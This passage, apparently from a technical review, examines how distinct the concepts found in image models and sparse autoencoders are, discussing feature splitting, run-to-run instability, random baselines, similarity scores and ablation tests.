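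A synthetic cat with strange colours and textures might still show correctly what the output unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues accept this for simple features, but they expect the similarity to appear by the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. The test covered only the output units of one network and used one method, so MACO or another later method might do better. The result may still explain why people in the prediction experiments found photographs more useful than synthetic images, since the network processes the two differently even when both produce a high activation.

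### One feature that becomes several

Sparse autoencoders produce many features that look like different concepts but may be the same one. Training a larger dictionary on the same model often replaces a broad feature with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) defines feature splitting by two conditions on the inputs that activate each feature. The narrow features' inputs must hardly overlap with one another, and together they must make up roughly the inputs that activate the broad feature.

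Most published examples come from language models. A feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into separate features for the digits, letters and other characters in that text. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature for punctuation that may split into features for question marks, periods and commas. Each new feature is easy to interpret, but the dictionary then lacks the general concept of punctuation, which the model may well use.

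Training can reward a dictionary for splitting one concept into two entries, because the split lowers the reconstruction error without making more entries active per image. Suppose a model represents every photograph of a grazing zebra by the activation vector (10, 3) and every photograph of a running zebra by (10, −3), and only one dictionary entry may be active per image. A single zebra entry in the direction (1, 0) reconstructs both as (10, 0), with a squared error of 9 for each image. If the dictionary has room for two zebra entries, one in the direction of each vector, the error falls to zero.

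The three standards now lead to different answers about the two zebra entries. The entries respond to different images, so they are two concepts by their responses. Their directions have a cosine of about 0.83, so they are nearly one concept by direction. If the later layers don't use the second number, changing either entry has almost the same effect on the output. People who looked at the exemplars would see grazing zebras in one set and running zebras in the other, and would probably report two clear concepts.

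The model may not contain two kinds of zebra. If the second number varied smoothly with how fast the animal was moving, a dictionary could still lower its error by cutting the range in half. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, says that training can favour a split even when the data has no finer features. The survey found no study that established separate causal roles for the features resulting from a split reported in the language model GPT-2 small. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning can't avoid splitting concepts that form a hierarchy. On this view, a split reflects the assumptions of the method as well as the model.

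A split may still reflect a real distinction. Distinguishing leatherbacks from other turtles may be useful to the model, and a small dictionary may have had no room for the distinction. Testing the effect of each narrow feature would help to separate real distinctions from artefacts, but *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that if a larger dictionary represents a concept as a sum of several entries, each entry carries only part of the concept's weight. An effect of 6 might become three effects of 2, and with a threshold of 3 we would conclude that none of the entries matters.

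A related problem, feature absorption, can make concepts look more distinct than they are. It occurs when a general feature fails to activate on some of the images it should cover because a narrower feature activates on them instead. For example, a "turtle" feature might not activate on leatherbacks because the dictionary also has a "leatherback" feature. The two exemplar sets would no longer overlap, and people would find it easier to assign new images to the right one. The concepts would therefore be more discernible, but the turtle feature would be less reliable for identifying images of turtles.

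Decomposing a model's parameters instead of its activations may avoid splitting. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) presents a method that does this. As the researchers gave the method more parts to work with, the number active at least once per million words or word fragments of text stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In the two activation-based methods they tested for comparison, that number kept growing. The new method therefore removes one source of arbitrariness, the researcher's choice of how many parts to allow. But a stable number of parts need not be the right number, and the evidence comes from language models and toy models.

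### Dictionaries that change between runs

Dictionaries can differ even at a fixed size. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same image model four times, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices made in training. They then paired up the entries of two dictionaries to make the average cosine as high as possible:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \cos\big(D_i,\, D'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

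where D_i is entry i of the first dictionary and π(i) is its partner in the second. If the dictionaries were identical apart from the order of their entries, the stability would be 1. For a TopK autoencoder on DINOv2, it was about 0.5.

Fel and colleagues take the average of 0.5 to mean, as a first approximation, that half the concepts reappear in a new run and the other half are replaced. But the average would also be 0.5 if every entry had a partner with a cosine of 0.5, in which case no concept would reappear exactly and none would be entirely new. In their own example, they judged that the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no counterpart in another, where its partner had a cosine of 0.58. That is a poor match, but far from the value near 0 expected for two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions.

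The image model was the same in every run, so the differences must come from the dictionaries. Two runs might divide the same group of zebra images differently, one by posture and the other by background. Someone who looked at the exemplars would find coherent, visually distinct concepts in each run, but would give two different accounts of what the model has learned.

To make dictionaries more stable, Fel and colleagues required each entry to be a weighted average of real activation vectors, and reported much better agreement between training runs. Brzozowski and Chung object that these runs all started from the same dictionary, so they agreed perfectly before training began. When they gave the runs different starting points in an experiment on a language model, the constraint slowed convergence. After 50 million tokens (words or fragments of words), the average distance between two constrained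 dictionaries was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary ones.

The objection applies to the proposed solution, not to the finding that ordinary dictionaries differ between runs. Other teams have also reported that finding, but they disagree about which kind of autoencoder is the least stable. Brzozowski and Chung suggest that such comparisons depend on what the researchers vary between runs and which features they count. A concept that reappears from different starting points is less likely to be an accident of one run, but it could also reappear because every run has the same bias toward splitting.

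### Coherent images without a learned concept

All of this assumes that the model has learned each concept. A coherent set of top-activating images doesn't establish this, since Szegedy and colleagues also found coherent sets for random directions, which the network wasn't trained to use.

The main reply is that units match labelled concepts more closely than random directions do, a point *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) takes from Bau and colleagues. But a match with a label doesn't show that the network uses the unit, so researchers also studied what units do. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that observing and manipulating single units reveals which visual concepts matter for recognising each type of scene. This is better evidence than any row of images that a unit is one of the model's own concepts,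 because it concerns the unit's role in the network's output.

The same doubt has come up for sparse autoencoders. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on language models whose parameters they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. For each autoencoder, they took 100 features, had a language model describe each one from the texts that activated it most, and tested whether the description was good enough to recognise the words on which the feature was active.

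In the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the features of the random versions scored about as well as those of the trained one. In smaller models, the random versions scored lower. As a control, the researchers gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that the word no longer had a consistent representation. The scores then fell nearly to chance, which shows that the test can detect meaningless features.

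Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure that a random network preserves or even strengthens. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe and requires no learning. In the random models, most features were tied to one or a few words, while in the later layers of the trained models, features responded to a wider range of words. Heap and colleagues tested only text, but an untrained image network might likewise preserve simple properties such as colour, and a feature whose top images are all red would look coherent.

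Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones. In earlier work, the same kind of score separated trained from random single-layer language models well, and autoencoders recovered far more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that chess is a special case, because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that most words are.

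In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, every decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point, with a cosine of at least 0.8. Its features scored 0.88 on a similar test of descriptions, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. The two also did about equally well on a test of effect, which checks whether changing a few features makes the model place Paris in a different country but still name its language correctly. Passing a test of effect therefore doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the model's own concepts.

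However, the encoder in this version could still learn which texts activate each feature, so the concepts were not random as functions from inputs to activations. Another version used a fixed random encoder, which is closer to the random directions of Szegedy and colleagues, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Fully trained autoencoders also rebuilt the activations significantly better in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on the test of effect in 20 of 30. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

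They also made a small comparison on images, between autoencoders trained on four layers of CLIP and others of the same design with random weights. They looked at photographs that activated each feature at several levels, and again judged them only by eye. Some trained features in two of the layers showed clearer themes than the random ones, but in the other two layers many trained features were ambiguous, and the difference was not always sharp.

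## Measuring distinctness without human eyes

People can't compare the millions of pairs of concepts in a large dictionary, and they can't see some of the differences. Researchers therefore also compute how similar two concepts are. They can compare the concepts' exemplar sets, their activations on the whole pool of images, another model's representations of the exemplars, or the parts of an image where each concept is active.

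### Shared exemplars and correlated activations

The simplest measure is the overlap of two exemplar sets, usually in the form of the Jaccard index:

$$J_{ij} = \frac{|X^i \cap X^j|}{|X^i \cup X^j|}.$$

This is the number of images in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It requires only the lists of top images and ignores the rest of the pool. The correlation of activations uses every image:

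$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_x (h_i(x)-\bar h_i)(h_j(x)-\bar h_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_x (h_i(x)-\bar h_i)^2\,\sum_x (h_j(x)-\bar h_j)^2}},$$

where h̄_i is the average activation of concept i. A feature and a copy of it with every activation doubled have a correlation of 1.

These are the results for the example with concepts A, B and C and eight images:

| Pair | Overlap at l = 3 | Overlap at l = 5 | Correlation over all eight images |
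|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.25 | −0.77 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.25 | −0.68 |

At l = 3, A and B overlap completely. But they are different concepts, because images 4 to 8 activate them differently, giving a correlation of 0.64.

However, the correlation also depends on the pool. Adding 92 images that activate neither A nor B raises it from 0.64 to 0.83, although neither concept has changed. This matters particularly for sparse autoencoder features, which are zero on most images. A high correlation can also hide a small but important difference. Suppose one feature has an activation of 1 on 2,500 of 50,000 images, and another on only 2,400 of those 2,500. Their correlation is about 0.98, even if the remaining 100 images are the ones a researcher cares about.

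*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) uses exemplar overlap to check a dictionary of 12,288 features trained on CLIP. Pach and colleagues took the top 16 training images for each feature and compared all 75 million pairs of features. Only about 16,000 pairs shared any images, and only 20 had a Jaccard index above 0.5, which requires at least 11 shared images. They conclude that the learned concepts are highly unique.

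The low overlap doesn't rule out that many of the features look alike, because the pool of images is so large. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training photographs per class. If the top 16 images for each of two zebra features were drawn at random from the zebra photographs, the two sets would have none in common about 82% of the time.

One way around this problem is to test how each concept responds to the other's exemplars. The extreme-activation distance, which Bykov, Deb and colleagues (2022) introduced in *DORA*, builds on this idea. Its main ingredient is the average activation of concept j on the inputs that activate concept i most:

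$$m_{ij} = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{x\in X^i} h_j(x).$$

Two zebra features with no top photographs in common would still respond strongly to each other's photographs. In the example, C's top three images activate C at 8 on average but A at only 1, so A and C are far apart. But the top three images for A and B activate both concepts at 8 on average, so comparing these averages doesn't show the difference between A and B, and neither does the overlap.

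### Similarity in another model's embedding space

Another solution is to compare what the exemplars show. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for an image, such that images with similar content get similar lists. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, pass each concept's exemplars through a separate model, such as CLIP or DINOv2, and average the embeddings. Write E(x) for the embedding of image x. The similarity of two concepts is then

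$$S_{ij} = \cos(e_i, e_j), \qquad e_i = \frac{1}{l}\sum_{x\in X^i} E(x).$$

For networks trained on ImageNet, each concept is represented by 30 exemplars, each cropped to the part that matters for the activation. Two features whose exemplars are different zebra photographs should get a similarity close to 1. Unlike exemplar overlap, this measure also works when the exemplars come from different pools.

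To describe a whole set of m concepts, they find each concept's most similar neighbour and average the results:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j\neq i} S_{ij}.$$

This redundancy score is more sensitive to duplicates than an average over all pairs, such as BotCL's distinctiveness loss. One identical pair among 20 otherwise unrelated concepts gives a redundancy of 0.1, compared with about 0.005 for BotCL's loss. But the score tends to rise with the number of concepts, because each has more candidates for its nearest neighbour. This may partly explain why Dreyer and colleagues found more redundancy in wider networks.

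SemanticLens also scores single concepts on clarity and polysemanticity. Clarity is the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of each pair of exemplars. To measure polysemanticity, SemanticLens clusters the exemplars into two groups, sums the embeddings in each group, and subtracts the cosine similarity between the two sums from 1. A unit that responds to both apples and sports fields should have low clarity and high polysemanticity.

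When Dreyer and colleagues trained a VGG-13 network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, its concepts became clearer but also more redundant. Someone who selected networks by clarity alone could therefore end up with many coherent concepts that look alike.

Dreyer and colleagues compared the scores with human judgement in separate studies of clarity, polysemanticity and similarity, with more than 218 participants in all. The correlations were above 0.74, which is good agreement for a computed score, although a correlation of 0.74 accounts for only about 55% of the variation. In an odd-one-out task with three concepts, the scores were often more accurate than the participants. They caution that online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, may not have done their best.

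Even a perfect measure of visual similarity wouldn't show whether two concepts have the same function. Dreyer and colleagues give the example of the stripes on a zebra and on a striped boarfish. The stripes look alike, but a model that has to distinguish the two animals may use them very differently.

### Overlap of image regions

Two concepts can also differ in where they respond within the same image. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) uses this difference to measure diversity, one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's three requirements for self-explaining networks. Its network classifies images using 50 learned concepts, about five for each class.

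For one image, they take the activation maps of the five concepts with the highest weights for the predicted class. A softmax function turns each map into positive values that add up to 1. Write S^1_p to S^5_p for the values of the five maps at position p. The score is

$$\text{diversity@5} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_p \max\big(S^1_p,\dots,S^5_p\big).$$

If all five maps are the same, the score is 0.2. If each concept responds at a single position and all five positions are different, it is 1. If two of the five share a position, it is 0.8.

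On the bird photographs of CUB, an ordinary ResNet-50 scored 51.6% and Q-SENN scored 78.1%. On ImageNet, the scores were 52.0% and 77.2%. Q-SENN has an advantage on this measure partly because its training penalises concepts used together that respond in the same place. It also restricts the weight between a concept and a class to three values (positive, negative or zero), and without this restriction its score on CUB fell to 64.4%.

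A difference in location is neither necessary nor sufficient for two concepts to be distinct. The colour of a wing and its pattern are different concepts in the same place, so they lower the score. But two concepts that both represent "eye" raise it if one responds to the left eye and the other to the right. The score also compares only the five concepts most important for one prediction, so it does not measure most pairs among the 50. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how well people can interpret the concepts still requires experiments with people.

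### Scores for one concept at a time

Some well-known automatic scores measure only whether a concept is coherent. The monosemanticity score by Pach and colleagues is similar to clarity but uses the whole pool instead of a fixed number of exemplars. It is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on pairs in which both images activate the concept strongly:

$$\text{MS}_k = \frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n\,\tilde a_m}.$$

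Here ã_n is the activation of feature k on image n, rescaled so that the lowest value in the pool is 0 and the highest is 1, and s_nm is the cosine between the embeddings of images n and m. The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the total weight. That would give a rarely active feature a score near zero, so the reported scores of 0.9 and above suggest that the researchers divided by the total weight.

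Suppose a feature has rescaled activations of 1 on each of two zebra images and 0.2 on a lorry image. The similarity is 0.9 between the zebras and 0.1 between each zebra and the lorry. The score is 0.94/1.4, or about 0.67. An exemplar set with only the two zebras would have a clarity of 0.9. The score is lower because it includes weaker activations, which exemplars leave out.

To test the score, Pach and colleagues showed people the top 16 images for each of two features and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, and the majority agreed with the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 55.7%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and rose steadily to more than 90% for the largest differences.

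The researchers also report that autoencoder features are much more monosemantic than CLIP's ordinary neurons. The neurons averaged 0.0135, with almost no variation, while features from the later layers averaged between 0.12 and 0.23. Part of this gap probably comes from how the score is calculated. An ordinary neuron is rarely close to its minimum activation, so nearly every image gets a substantial weight, and the score is close to the average similarity between any two images. This would also explain why the neurons score almost the same. The low scores therefore don't establish that each neuron's top images were unrelated.

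The machine interpretability score, which Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) present in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automates the forced-choice test by replacing the person with a computed measure of similarity between the query images and the exemplars. Zimmermann and colleagues had published more than 130,000 human responses from their earlier study so that automated measures could be compared with them. Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* reports that the score correlates strongly with these responses and ranks networks in the same order. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel also tested the score's predictions in a new experiment with people. However, a correct ranking of networks doesn't guarantee a correct score for every unit.

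Neither score can detect duplicates, because each considers one concept at a time.

### Inheriting another model's blind spots

An embedding can separate two concepts only if the embedding model represents the difference between them. For example, the captions CLIP learned from rarely mention the exact angle of a curve. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to the exemplars of two curve detectors for slightly different angles, the detectors will count as duplicates. An embedding may also make the opposite error and separate two sets of zebra photographs by differences in lighting or blur unrelated to either concept.

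Researchers can check the measurement by repeating it with a different model. Pach and colleagues studied features of CLIP but computed their main scores with DINOv2, which learned from images without captions. They then repeated the comparison with human judgement using a smaller version of CLIP. For pairs whose DINOv2 scores differed by 0.2 to 0.3, people's judgements matched the DINOv2 scores 71% of the time and the CLIP scores 74% of the time. The two rates were also close for most other pairs. This is good evidence that the agreement with people doesn't depend on one embedding model. The scores do depend on the model, however. Ordinary neurons averaged 0.0135 with DINOv2 and about 0.48 with CLIP, so a threshold chosen for one can't be used for the other.

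Researchers can also choose a model that suits the images. To study a network that detects skin cancer, Dreyer and colleagues used a version of CLIP trained on photographs of skin lesions. They found that, on ordinary photographs, newer and more capable versions of CLIP more closely matched people's judgments of which concepts are similar.

Agreement with people can validate a measure only for differences that people see. If two concepts differ only in a faint texture that neither the participants nor the embedding model can detect, the measure will match people's judgments and still be wrong. The published averages also include many easy comparisons. A measure of distinctness is most useful for pairs that look nearly identical, and a high overall correlation doesn't show that it works for those. Exemplar overlap, activation correlation and the extreme-activation distance don't depend on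 what people or an embedding model can detect, because they use only the activations of the model under study.

The same worry applies to multimodal language models, which take images as input and are increasingly used to judge concepts. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, had GPT-4.1 write a label for each concept from a set of images. They then gave GPT-4.1 the label and new images and asked which ones showed the concept. The score combines the share of the images it picked that were activating images with the share of all activating images that it picked. With equal numbers of activating and non-activating images, guessing scores about 50%.

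One check of the method used computer-generated faces with known attributes and a direction trained for each attribute. The true labels scored 88.2%, and the labels that GPT-4.1 wrote scored 85.2%. The true labels scored below 100% partly because the directions don't match the attributes perfectly. These results are encouraging evidence that the judge works for attributes of faces, but the comparison is with known labels, not human judgement. For autoencoder features of tissue slides and satellite images, which have no known labels, the best scores were only around 70%.

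A low score can mean that the label is wrong or that the judge can't detect what it describes. Failing to detect a property does less harm here than in an embedding, because the method compares the judge's answers with actual activations. The judge will do badly, and the concept will look less coherent than it is. But if a judge has to decide whether two exemplar sets show the same thing, missing a property makes different concepts look the same.

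A researcher could adapt the method to test distinctness by taking the label for feature 12 and checking whether the judge's answers predict the activations of feature 12 better than those of feature 840. If the label is just "zebra" and both features respond to zebras, the answers will predict both equally well. That would show that the label doesn't separate the two features, though they could still be different concepts.

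Meissen and colleagues also found a problem for every measure that relies on top images. A feature for weakly stained tissue could respond most strongly to empty slides. On the tissue slides, labels written from the top images scored 63.6%, while labels written from a random sample of activating images, excluding the weakest 40%, scored 69.9%. If two unrelated features both have empty slides among their strongest activations, their exemplar sets will overlap and have similar embeddings.

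Researchers who study text features have similar concerns about automatic judges. *ScopeSAE* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score features and checks its annotations against human annotations. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines structural shortcuts in the data used to evaluate these scores. Checking a judge against people or known labels is useful, but the check should include pairs of concepts that are hard to tell apart.

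### Switching concepts off

Similarity scores describe what activates two concepts, but the concepts may still affect the model's output differently. To find out, a researcher can set one concept's activation to zero, record how the output changes, restore it, and do the same with the other concept. Write f(x) for the model's scores for all classes and f₋ᵢ(x) for its scores with concept i switched off. The effect of concept i on image x is

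$$\Delta_i(x) = f_{-i}(x) - f(x).$$

If Δ_i and Δ_j are clearly different on the same images, the concepts are functionally distinct, even if all their exemplars look alike. For example, suppose that switching off two zebra features has these effects on a photograph of a zebra:

| Feature switched off | Change in the "zebra" score | Change in the "horse" score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −4 | 0 |
| 840 | −4 | +3 |

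Both features support the answer "zebra", but feature 840 also counts against "horse". No comparison of their exemplars could have revealed this.

In the last layer of many classifiers, the effects follow directly from the weights. Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VisionLogic*, write the score of class k as

$$F_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j W_{kj}\,h_j(x),$$

where b_k is a constant and W_kj is the weight of feature j for class k. Switching off feature j therefore changes the score by −W_kj h_j(x). If the weights of two features are proportional across all classes, the features affect the classes in the same proportions. For concepts in earlier layers, the rest of the network has to run again with the changed activation.

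An active feature doesn't necessarily have much influence on the prediction. For each image, Geng and colleagues add up the features' contributions to the predicted class, starting with the largest, until the features included are enough to reproduce the prediction. In one class of a vision transformer, one feature was active on 78.1% of the images but was included on only 10.0%. The features left out may still affect the scores, but they aren't needed to reproduce the prediction.

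VisionLogic also blurs a region of the image and checks whether the feature falls below its threshold. If not, it tries a larger region. Applied to two zebra features, this could show that one depends on the stripes and the other on the ears. In a study with 465 participants, people who saw these explanations predicted the model's answers on new images better than people who saw explanations from two older methods. The improvement over both was significant in two of three scenarios. The study did not test whether people could tell similar features apart.

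Raising a concept's activation can also show how it affects a model's output. Pach and colleagues connected their autoencoder to LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They showed LLaVA a plain white image, set one feature to a high value, and asked the model to say in one word what was in the image. They repeated this for 1,000 features and used CLIP to score how well each answer matched the feature's top images. Raising the feature increased the average score from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283.

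The features' effects tended to match the images that activated them most. For example, lowering the value of the feature for knives made LLaVA stop mentioning the knives in a photograph, while it still described the strawberries next to them. To test whether two features are distinct, one could set each of them to the same value in turn and compare the answers. If both produce "zebra", a one-word answer is too coarse to separate them, and comparing the probabilities of many possible answers would be more informative.

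Switching off one concept at a time can miss a concept's effect when another concept can substitute for it. Suppose a later unit outputs the larger of two concepts' activations, and both are 5. Switching off either one leaves the output at 5, so neither appears to have an effect, but switching off both lowers it to 0. The researcher therefore has to switch them off together as well as separately.

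Dreyer and colleagues used their labels to search a late layer of the skin cancer network, and found that 40 of its 512 neurons responded to irrelevant things such as rulers, plasters and reddened skin. Removing all 40 reduced the network's sensitivity to these things only slightly. When the researchers gave the photographs a red tint, accuracy on lesions other than melanoma still fell by more than 20%. Other neurons probably carried some of the same information, although their exemplars had not led to the same labels. Retraining the network on images with artificially added rulers, plasters and red tints reduced this sensitivity much more.

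The results of interventions also depend on which images a researcher tests. If two sparse autoencoder features are never active on the same image, the researcher can't compare their effects image by image and has to either compare averages or artificially set both features to the same value.

Switching off each of 8,192 features on 1,000 images takes about 8 million runs of the network, which is manageable. Switching off every pair would take about 34 billion, which is too many. A researcher could instead use correlations and embeddings to find pairs that may be duplicates, and switch off two concepts together only for those pairs.
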